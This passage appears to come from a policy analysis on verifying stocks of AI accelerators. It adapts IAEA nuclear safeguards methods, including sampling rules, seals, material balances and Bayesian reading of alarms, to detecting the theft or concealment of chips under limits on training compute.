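Check-ins also raise false alarms, because a server that breaks down can go silent just as a stolen one would. The 32,000-GPU training job mentioned earlier had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a company with 12,000 servers of eight accelerators each would have about 28 interruptions a day, or 10,000 a year, which is too many to investigate each one as a possible theft. If the company sends someone only when a server has been silent for a week, and 1 percent of interruptions last that long, staff would make about 100 visits a year.

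Detecting a large theft doesn't have to take a week, though. If 10,000 accelerators disappeared from the racks, 1,250 servers would stop responding at once, compared with the usual 28 in a day. Someone should investigate such a large gap the same day, even though a power failure is the likelier cause.

Check-ins don't entirely replace the physical count, because the owner controls the software that compiles the list. Someone still has to compare that list with the chips in the racks.

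### An interval for each zone

The right interval depends on which theft the regime is meant to catch and how long the response takes. Suppose the goal is to stop a run of 10²⁴ operations on 1,000 stolen H100s, which takes 29 days. If staff need a week to trace discrepancies and the authorities need another week to find and shut down the cluster, that leaves 15 days to detect the theft. A monthly count would be too slow, and Cochran criticized the IAEA's one-month goal for the same reason. Counts every two weeks would be just fast enough.

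The table applies this goal to the seven zones proposed earlier, assuming that a thief needs at least two weeks to package dies and build them into servers.

| Zone | Suggested interval | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wafer fab | 1 month | Dies can't train anything until someone packages them |
| Packaging and test | 2 weeks | Large stocks of finished accelerators |
| Server assembly | 2 weeks | Chips are ready to use |
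| Distributor | 2 weeks, or 3 months for stocks under 100 chips | A small stock would need 289 days for the run |
| Data center | Daily check-in, 2 weeks for chips outside running servers, 1 year for a full physical count | Software covers most of the stock |
| Repair | 2 weeks, or 3 months for stocks under 100 chips | As for distributors |
| Destruction | Before each batch goes into the shredder | Nobody can count the chips afterward |

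The three-month interval is safe only if small holders act separately. If ten of them might each put 100 chips into a shared pool, all ten need a count every two weeks.

With a limit of 10²⁷ operations, balances could be closed much less often. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, the two proposals with that limit, would also cap the speed of a single cluster, at the equivalent of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s respectively. Even 100,000 stolen H100s would need 289 days to reach the limit, so a count every six months would leave more than three months to respond.

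At the other extreme, 10,000 stolen H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in three days, and no practical schedule of hand counts would detect the theft in time. The regime would have to rely on guards, seals and an immediate response when many servers stop responding.

For the company with 100,000 accelerators, the two-week schedule would take about 17,000 hours of work a year, with 8,700 for the chips outside running servers and 8,300 for the full count. That would occupy about ten people full-time to keep track of chips worth roughly $3 billion at 2025 prices.

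## How many chips must an inspector check?

The closing count comes from the chips' owner, so an inspector has to verify that the chips on the owner's list exist. Scanning all 100,000 accelerators in the earlier example would take 8,300 hours. A random sample can take as little as 25 hours, but it reliably reveals only large shortfalls.

An entry on the list is false if it does not correspond to a working accelerator of the declared type, or if the owner also counts the same accelerator elsewhere. Staff should correct honest record errors before the inspector draws the sample. Each check then has a yes-or-no answer, unlike the measurements used to calculate the D statistic. Statisticians call this an attributes test.

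### The sample-size rule

Suppose that d of the N chips on a list are false and the inspector checks n chips at random. Any one false chip has a probability of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. If the false chips escaped independently of each other, all of them would escape with probability (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of missing them all, and solving for n gives the rule that the IAEA uses:

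**n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up**

Whether one false chip escapes the sample isn't quite independent of whether another does. If one is outside the sample, the next is slightly more likely to be in it, so the rule gives a few more checks than necessary. The statistics volume of the agency's technical manual, IAEA (1982), has an example with 360 containers of plutonium, in which the rule gives 48 checks and a closer approximation gives 46.

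The table applies the rule to 100,000 chips with β = 5 percent:

| False chips | Checks needed | Hours at five minutes each | Chance that 300 checks find one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 300 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 2,950 | 246 | 26% |
| 10 | 25,900 | 2,160 | 3% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 7,920 | 0.3% |

The number of checks depends mainly on the share of false chips. If 1 percent are false, 300 checks are enough whether the stock is 100,000 chips or a million.

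A sample can't rule out a few missing chips, because most samples would contain none of them. An inspector who checks 300 chips and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that fewer than 1,000 are false. But if ten were false, the inspector would still find nothing wrong 97 percent of the time. The same limit applies to inspections of plant shipments. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) says in its guidance that sampling can never prove that a pest is absent, only that infestation is below a specified level.

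Whether the loss of a handful of chips matters depends on what the inspector is trying to prevent. The IAEA chooses d by dividing the amount it wants to detect by the amount in each item. For chips, the amount could come from a limit on training. For example, 320 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, while ten would need about eight years. To detect the loss of 320 H100s from a stock of 100,000, an inspector would need to check about 930 chips.

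### False chips at one site

If the inspector draws the sample from the whole list, it makes no difference where the false chips are. But if the 100,000 chips are spread evenly over 100 sites, a sample of 300 will involve about 95 of them. An inspector may prefer to visit fewer sites and check more chips at each. The table shows the chance of finding at least one of 1,000 false chips with about 300 checks:

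| Where the false chips are | 300 chips from the whole list | 30 chips at each of 10 random sites | 3 chips at each of the 100 sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 at every site | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 500 at each of two sites | 95% | 19% | 98% |
| All at one site | 95% | 10% | 100% |

Visiting ten sites saves travel but works badly if the false chips are concentrated, because the inspector will probably miss the sites that hold them. Checking three chips at every site works at least as well as sampling from the whole list, wherever the false chips are.

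The same problem arises within a site. Suppose each server holds eight accelerators and the 1,000 false chips fill 125 servers. Checking every chip in 38 servers takes 304 checks but has only a 32 percent chance of finding a false one. Checking one chip in each of 300 servers has a 95 percent chance.

The IAEA manual shows why it is safe to sample every site at the same rate. At each site, the inspector checks enough chips that, if the whole loss were there, the chance of missing it would be β. If only a fraction w of the loss is there, the chance of missing it is β^w. These chances multiply across sites and the fractions add up to 1, so the chance of missing the loss at every site is β, however the diverter splits it. In the manual's example, a diverter takes 1,500 kg of uranium from up to seven groups of items. For three ways of splitting the loss, the chance of missing it was 4.3 to 4.9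 percent, against a design value of 5 percent.

Inspectors need to sample faster chips at a higher rate, because a thief needs fewer of them to get the same computing power. If the goal is set in H100-equivalents, inspectors need to sample an accelerator equivalent to 2.5 H100s at about 2.5 times the rate for an H100.

### When a check can err

The calculations so far assume that checking a false chip always exposes it. If a check exposes a false chip only with probability q, the inspector has to divide the sample size by q. At q = 80 percent, finding at least one of 1,000 false chips takes 374 checks instead of 300. When few chips are false, even a complete count may not be enough. With ten false chips and a q of 20 percent, an inspector who checked all 100,000 chips would find at least one false chip only 89 percent of the time.

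This calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. If there is a 20 percent chance that a type of imitation defeats the inspector's method every time, the chance of detection cannot exceed 80 percent, however many chips the inspector checks. Such an error is like a calibration bias, and only a second, different method can reduce it.

Checks can also wrongly reject genuine chips. Under the IAEA manual, a single defective item counts as detection. If 0.1 percent of genuine chips fail a check, perhaps because a label is unreadable, 26 percent of samples of 300 will contain at least one failure. With 2,950 checks, the figure is 95 percent. Inspectors should therefore examine a chip that fails more closely before anyone accuses the owner.

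### Random sites at short notice

An inspector who can't visit all 100 sites at once can choose ten at random each month. If 1,000 chips stay missing from one site, the inspector has a 10 percent chance of visiting it in the first month, 47 percent within six months and 72 percent within a year. That is slow, since 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, but the owner can never be sure that a site will escape inspection.

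The notice period must be shorter than the time needed to bring chips back, or the chance of detection may fall to zero. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week for others. It can also carry out some routine inspections unannounced. At fuel fabrication plants, it uses short-notice random inspections, for which the operator submits its data almost in real time. A chip owner could likewise submit its list before learning which site or serial numbers the inspector has chosen.

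*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, assuming inspectors give more attention to larger sites. If all sites were the same size, those 420 visits would be enough for about 140 sites with 7,000 chips each, provided that every visit to the right site exposed the diversion. But a sample of 30 chips at such a site would reliably expose it only if roughly 700 chips were false. To detect smaller diversions, inspectors would have to count most of the chips at each site.

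### Shavit's scheme and its successors

The idea of inspecting a random sample of AI chips comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which asks how governments could verify compliance with rules on large training runs. In Shavit's scheme, each chip's firmware occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights held in the chip's memory. Inspectors pick chips from an ownership directory, confirm their serial numbers, read the records and look for tampering. They need to find only one chip that took part in a prohibited run.

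For a run that lasts exactly one inspection period of t days, Shavit's formula becomes

**n = ln β / ln(1 − qd/N)**

Here d is the number of chips in the run, and q = 1 − e^(−ft) is the chance that a given one has made a record in t days, if it makes f records a day on average. With one record every ten days on average and a period of 30 days, q is 95 percent. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are in the run, the formula gives 314 checks for β = 5 percent. The IAEA's rule gives 315 when its result is divided by the same q, so the two rules are almost identical, although Shavit's "false" chips are present and misused instead of missing.

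Shavit calculated how many chip checks a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a training run within 30 days of its end. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, catching a run the size of GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ operations) would take 24,300 checks, but catching one of about 10²⁵ operations would take only 771. If there were ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks a year each, that would require 232 inspectors; the IAEA had 280 in 2021. Lowering the limit to 10²⁴ operations would require about ten times as many inspectors.

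Sampling is the easier part of the scheme. Inspectors would also have to match the recorded weights to the owner's account of the training, and Shavit left open the problem of how to do this securely. Inspectors who only count chips don't need such a method, because an owner who can't produce a requested chip fails the check.

A later proposal, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six layers of verification, including security features on the chips, devices that monitor network traffic, and whistleblower programs. According to the paper, many of the technologies still have to be built or stress-tested. Other later proposals kept the random checks but left out the training records. For example, ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* proposes that sellers register controlled chips and that US officials randomly check whether the registered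 owner still has them.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, consider such checks feasible within about a year. One obstacle is that inspectors need an up-to-date list of chips to sample from. US export filings show cumulative shipments rather than current holdings, and the general record-keeping rules don't require owners to keep inventory logs.

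Avellar and Grunewald also discuss random return requests, in which an owner has 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Inspectors don't have to travel, so they can sample from the whole list of chips, but a chip that arrives on time was only probably in the country. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centers already replace failed chips. They cite a study of 1,056 GPUs with a replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, so one sample of 300 would increase the number of chips removed that year by two-thirds. No export control system uses this method yet.

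### What a check has to establish

IAEA inspectors verify the location, identity, quantity and composition of nuclear material. For a chip, the corresponding check has three parts:

| The inspector has to establish that | Possible check |
| --- | --- |
| the item is present | Choose a serial number after the owner has submitted the list, then go and see the unit |
| it is a working accelerator of the declared type | Switch it on and run a short job with a known result and running time |
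| nobody counts it elsewhere | Read the identity held in the chip and compare it with every other list |

Smugglers have reportedly copied identity labels in some cases, so a matching label establishes none of the three with certainty. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number and confirming them with a cryptographic test while they are powered on. But if the inspector confirms only chips that look suspicious, a good imitation will never be tested. The inspector therefore needs to run the cryptographic test on a separate random sample. To find one of 1,000 imitations among 100,000 chips, the inspector must again test about 300 chips, and each test takes longer than a five-minute scan.

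### Identity held in the chip

In the cryptographic test, the inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips can already prove their identity this way, but *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) and *5G CATS* (2026) point out that the proof does not show where the chip is. An inspector standing next to the server can solve this by disconnecting it from outside networks before the test.

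The test depends on the key staying secret, but someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract it. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, therefore tried to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes parts of a chip race each other to update a counter, and the order in which they finish serves as a fingerprint. On 24 rented H200s, one run of about three seconds identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. Telling 24 chips apart is much easier than telling 100,000 apart. Tee and Happel haven't established whether the fingerprints stay stable as chips age or change temperature, or whether an adversary could simulate them.

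A remote version would use a chip's reply time to set an upper bound on its distance. Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary prototype for the H100. Like Nvidia's tracking software, the method can't cover chips in storage or transit. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

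### Simultaneous counts and seals

If an owner lists the same serial number at two sites, software can find the duplicate by comparing the complete lists, but it can't detect that one site has lent its chips to another for the inspection. The IAEA calls this borrowing and counters it by inspecting several facilities at once or within a short period. Inspectors could check running servers by having them all check in at the same minute, if the replies can be trusted. For chips on shelves, inspectors would need a team at every site or a ban on moving chips until the last count is finished. The method is established for nuclear material, but nobody has shown that it works for a large stock of chips.

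Seals reduce the work of repeated counts. Suppose inspectors count 4,000 spare accelerators once and seal them in 40 crates of 100. At the next visit, they can check 40 seals instead of 4,000 chips and recount only the crates with a broken or suspicious seal. A seal check is also an attributes test, and the IAEA notes that planners often assume it is error-free. That assumption is optimistic, so inspectors should still open a few randomly chosen crates.

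Seals are less suitable for servers in use, because technicians have to open the servers for repairs. At a replacement rate of 0.45 percent, a company with 100,000 accelerators would break a seal more than once a day, and each time someone would have to record the new chip and reseal the server. Existing seals work on crates, but Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to design and manufacture.

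## What could a national chip balance detect?

An inspector can't determine from one owner's list whether the country as a whole has lost chips. That requires closing a balance for the whole country. No government is known to do this, so the following example uses an invented country and invented error figures.

### An invented country

The country starts the year with about 1,000,000 accelerators. Nobody has counted them, so officials estimate the number from chip makers' sales records, with a standard deviation of 5 percent. During the year the country imports 300,000 chips and exports 20,000. Owners report 50,000 retirements, mostly based on assumed failure rates. In December inspectors complete the first national count and find 1,230,000 chips. The book inventory is also 1,230,000, so the inventory difference is zero.

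If all the errors are independent, their variances add up as they do for a plutonium plant:

| Term | Chips | Relative error | Standard deviation (chips) | Variance (million chips²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 | 5% | 50,000 | 2,500.0 |
| Imports | 300,000 | 1% | 3,000 | 9.0 |
| Exports | 20,000 | 2% | 400 | 0.2 |
| Retirements | 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 | 100.0 |
| Closing count | 1,230,000 | 0.1% | 1,230 | 1.5 |
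| Whole balance | | | 51,100 | 2,610.7 |

At a false alarm probability of 5 percent, the threshold is about 84,000 chips. By the 3.29-sigma rule, a loss has to reach about 168,000 chips before the test detects it 95 percent of the time. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data center had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. The test would miss a theft of 100,000 chips 38 percent of the time.

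The opening stock contributes 96 percent of the variance, so more accurate figures for anything else would barely reduce the detectable loss. If inspectors verified retirements to within 2 percent instead of 20, the detectable loss would fall only from 168,000 to 165,000 chips.

The second year starts from the December count instead of an estimate. If the flows are the same and nothing goes missing, the closing count will be 1,460,000. The table shows the variances with estimated retirements and with retirements that inspectors have verified to within 2 percent.

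| | Estimated retirements | Verified retirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening count (million chips²) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Imports | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Exports | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Retirements | 100.0 | 1.0 |
| Closing count | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Whole balance | 112.8 | 13.8 |
| Sigma (chips) | 10,600 | 3,700 |
| Loss caught 95% of the time (chips) | 35,000 | 12,000 |
| Chance of catching a loss of 10,000 chips | 24% | 85% |

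Retirements account for 89 percent of the variance in the first column, and imports account for 65 percent in the second. If customs officers also matched imports by serial number and cut the import error to 0.1 percent, the detectable loss would fall to about 7,300 chips. Most of the remaining variance would then come from the two counts. A new regime should therefore pay for a census first, then for the collection of dead chips, and then for better customs data.

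The figure of 0.1 percent for error in the counts allows for errors that affect many items at once, such as a warehouse left off the list of sites. If the only errors were independent missed scans, the figure might be too large for items with serial numbers, because such errors largely average out.

### Chips that never enter the book

The balance improves so much in the second year because a count replaces the estimate of the opening stock. But the count includes only the chips that inspectors could see.

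Suppose the country had 1,060,000 chips at the start and its government hid 60,000 of them before the first count. The officials' estimate of 1,000,000 is too low by 1.2 standard deviations, which is unremarkable. The first balance shows no difference, and the hidden chips aren't in the second year's opening stock, so they can't cause a difference in that year's balance or any later one. Even if the estimate had been correct, the difference of 60,000 would have been below the threshold of 84,000.

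Workers find plutonium holdup when they clean out the equipment, but no comparable step reveals a hidden store of chips. Better accounting in later years doesn't reveal it either, because that makes the balance more sensitive to chips that leave the declared stock, and the hidden chips were never part of that stock.

Chips from outside the declared supply chain have the same effect. If a secret packaging line makes 5,000 accelerators for a secret data center, they appear neither in the receipts nor in the count. Inspectors would notice them only if somebody moved them to a declared site, where their serial numbers would be unexpected.

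Nuclear safeguards have the same limit. The IAEA calls a declaration correct if the material it lists is as described, and complete if it leaves nothing out. A material balance tests correctness, but the IAEA's dispute with North Korea was mainly about completeness. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium. Chemical analysis of samples from its facilities indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and probably more of it, which a balance of the declared 90 grams could not have revealed.

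Manufacturers' sales records are probably the best independent evidence of a country's opening stock of chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect a "census" of existing chips to rely on these records and on any government registries. They warn that perfect coverage would be difficult, partly because governments may be able to force companies under their control to falsify records. A country that imports its chips should therefore be easier to verify than one that makes its own, because it has less influence over the seller.

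The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days after it takes effect to locate and inventory its large concentrations of chips and move them to declared facilities. That is a tight schedule for an honest government, but a dishonest one would have much longer because it could start hiding chips as soon as negotiations began. Sales records from before the negotiations would therefore be especially valuable, since nobody yet had a treaty-related reason to falsify them. Finding the hidden sites would take other methods, such as satellite images or power records.

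### How much of the world's stock can outsiders trace?

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace much of this remainder, which would leave "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for. They use this figure as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

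These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI attributes 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or 14.3 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, to five American companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Adding its estimates of about 550,000 for xAI and 850,000 for the cloud company CoreWeave gives 15.7 million, the figure Koopmanschap and Barten give for traced chips. The number of physical chips could be quite different.

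The estimates also have wide margins of error. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its 90 percent intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's own TPU chips at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. The width of that interval alone, 1.4 million, is larger than the million chips supposedly unaccounted for.

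A spreadsheet error can be just as large. On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reported that the database had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category "Other", which had inflated both that category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. The correction reduced the apparently untraced stock by that amount, although nobody had located any chips.

The untraced remainder is therefore not an inventory difference, which requires records and a physical count of the same stock. Epoch AI has neither for the world as a whole. It estimates total sales, mostly from revenue, and then subtracts what it can attribute to particular owners. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives several innocent reasons why chips may end up in the remainder:

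| Reason | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The owner is known but too small to list separately | Tesla reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 |
| The type of owner is known, but not each owner's share | Dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the remaining Nvidia chips |
| The chips are part of a national project | Such projects made up 15 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 |
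| The chips are still on their way | Nvidia books a sale when a server maker receives the chips, before the final customer has them |

The total of 20.2 million chips also doesn't subtract chips that owners have scrapped, and it leaves out Nvidia's unsold inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. It covers only five chip designers, so it would miss a hidden cluster of chips from a smaller Chinese designer. The million untraced chips are therefore not a strict upper bound.

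Some of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents with other owners may still be suspicious, because most smuggled chips seem to pass through server makers and smaller Asian cloud companies. This group is large enough to include all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents.

Knowing a chip's owner is also less useful to an inspector than knowing its location. Public data shows who owns 78 percent of the world's AI computing power, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't track where chips are. A separate Epoch AI project has identified the facilities that house about 15 percent of the 20.2 million, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

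All these figures are for the end of 2025, and the stock is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s. That is a tenth of the world total at the end of 2025.

Estimates for China show how uncertain a national opening stock can be. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk article reached nearly the same number by estimating the compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models.

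About a million of the 2.8 million are in data centers abroad that Chinese companies rent, so they would belong in other countries' balances. The other 1.8 million consist of three parts:

| Source of the chips | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |

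If the three errors are independent and roughly normal, the total has a standard deviation of about 390,000 H100-equivalents, or 21 percent. A first balance that started from this estimate would reliably detect a loss only if it were at least about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or 70 percent of the stock. The 5 percent error assumed for the invented country is therefore optimistic for a country that makes some of its own chips and smuggles in others.

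### What is a significant quantity of chips?

Whether being able to detect a loss of 12,000 chips is good enough depends on what someone could do with fewer. The closest equivalent to the IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium is the number of chips that could complete a prohibited training run before anyone notices the theft.

A thief who steals chips just after an annual count has about a year to use them before the next one. The table uses the earlier training-time formula and H100 assumptions to calculate how many chips would be needed to finish a training run in that year. The last column shows the largest sigma at which the test would detect a significant quantity 95 percent of the time.

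| Limit on training | Significant quantity (H100s) | Sigma required (chips) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ operations | 80 | 24 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 790 | 240 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79,000 | 24,000 |

The invented country meets the last requirement from the second year onward, even with estimated retirements. It falls far short of the first two because its sigma would be about 2,200 chips even with verified retirements and matched imports. Under a strict limit on training, a national total is too imprecise, so inspectors have to rely on serial numbers and checks at individual sites.

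Limits on the speed of a cluster, such as the 10,000 H100s in *A Narrow Path*, provide a second definition, which doesn't depend on the time available. If retirements are verified, the national balance would detect a loss of 10,000 H100s 85 percent of the time. But *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would also require licenses for much smaller clusters, starting at about 100 H100s in the first and 1,000 in the second, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Losses of that size would be too small for the national balance to detect.

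Whichever definition a treaty uses, the significant quantity for chips won't stay the same for long. The IAEA still uses 8 kg for plutonium because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate cited earlier, a significant quantity of 10,000 H100s shrinks to about 370 in three years.

Meanwhile, the flows that inspectors have to measure are growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If a country's imports grew at that rate and the relative error of its import records stayed the same, the absolute error from imports would also grow 2.5-fold in a year. If the significant quantity fell threefold in the same year, the error would become 7.5 times larger relative to that quantity. A treaty would therefore need a procedure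 for revising the significant quantity, and its inspectors would have to keep improving the records to maintain the same chance of detection.

A large theft could also be spread across many sites. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across several distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. If so, losing 100 chips from each of a hundred sites is as serious as losing 10,000 from one. The significant quantity should then apply to the whole country, which is the best argument for closing a national balance in addition to the local ones.

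Negotiators can use these calculations to work out what a given number of chips could do, but not how much risk to accept. An article in War on the Rocks describes the same problem in nuclear test ban negotiations. Each government proposed a number that reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty it could accept, and neither number came from a seismologist.

### Counting chips or computing power

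If the significant quantity is set in H100-equivalents, the balance should probably use the same unit, because chips differ so much in performance. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which have the arithmetic performance of only 224,000 H100s. A B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. A loss of 10,000 chips could therefore be about 1,500 H100-equivalents if they were H20s, or about 25,000 if they were B200s.

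Suppose a country has 600,000 H20s and 400,000 B200s, and the balance for each model has a standard deviation of 1 percent of that model's stock. Inspectors can test the total count, the total in H100-equivalents, or each model separately. The table gives the chance of an alarm when the overall false alarm probability is 5 percent. In the last row, a thief replaces the stolen B200s with undeclared H20s, and inspectors record every chip's model correctly.

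| Theft | Total count | H100-equivalents | Each model separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 B200s | 40% | 80% | 71% |
| 10,000 H20s | 40% | 7% | 40% |
| 10,000 B200s, replaced by H20s | 5% | 76% | 71% |

The H100-equivalent test is best at detecting the loss of powerful chips and can barely detect the loss of H20s. That is reasonable only if the conversion factor reflects what the treaty is meant to limit. The factor is based on arithmetic speed, which matters most for training. ChinaTalk points out that the H20 has unusually good memory and is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. If a treaty also limited how many AI systems a country can run, the H20's weight of 0.15 would badly understate the loss of those chips.

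Separate balances for each model avoid most of this problem. They detect the theft of B200s almost as often as the weighted total does, and negotiators can change the conversion factors later without a recount. With dozens of models, however, each test would need a higher threshold, so inspectors would have to test a few groups of similar chips instead. They can still keep the records by serial number and model, and use H100-equivalents to decide how serious a difference is. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 similarly listed both their capital ships and the ships' tonnage, as Scher and colleagues note.

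### What an alarm means

Suppose that the invented country's second balance, with estimated retirements, raises an alarm. The test has a false alarm probability of 5 percent, but this doesn't mean that the country is 95 percent likely to have diverted chips. That probability also depends on how likely a diversion was in the first place. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

**Odds after the alarm = odds before × (detection probability / false alarm probability)**

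If one of 100 such countries has diverted 35,000 chips, the test will probably detect the diversion. It will also raise about five false alarms among the other 99 countries, so only about one alarm in six will be genuine.

The table shows how the probability of a diversion changes with the result of the test, for a diverter who would take either 35,000 or 10,000 chips:

| Probability before the test | 35,000 chips, alarm | 35,000 chips, no alarm | 10,000 chips, alarm | 10,000 chips, no alarm |
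| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 16% | 0.05% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 68% | 0.6% | 35% | 8% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 83% | 44% |

The last column shows that the absence of an alarm can be weak evidence that no chips were taken. If a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival has taken 10,000 chips, a balance without an alarm lowers that probability only to 44 percent, because the test would miss a theft of that size three times out of four.

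The size of the difference contains more information than the alarm does. For a difference of x chips and a suspected loss of M, the ratio of detection to false alarm probability in the formula gives way to the likelihood ratio:

**Likelihood ratio = exp[(xM − M²/2) / σ²]**

If the suspected loss is 35,000 chips, a difference of 17,500, just at the alarm threshold, has a likelihood ratio of about 1. That difference is about as likely with the diversion as without it, so a 10 percent prior probability of diversion should stay at 10 percent even though the test has raised an alarm. A difference of 25,000 raises the probability to 53 percent, and one of 35,000 raises it to 96 percent.

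These probabilities also assume that sigma covers every innocent error. In a real registry, a customs office might confuse dies with accelerators, or a clerk might post a large shipment in the wrong year. If mistakes like these raised the actual false alarm probability from 5 to 20 percent, an alarm would lift a prior probability of 10 percent to 35 percent instead of 68 percent.

The prior has to come from outside the balance, for example from intelligence reports or the country's record under other agreements, and governments will disagree about it. After the same alarm, an ally that started with a 1 percent probability of diversion would still consider an innocent explanation much more likely, while a rival that started at 50 percent would be almost certain of a diversion. Inspectors can't resolve this by changing the threshold, but they can publish the difference and its sigma so that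 each government can use its own prior. They can also ask the country to account for individual serial numbers. Finding 20,000 of the missing chips in a warehouse would give even the rival reason to reconsider.
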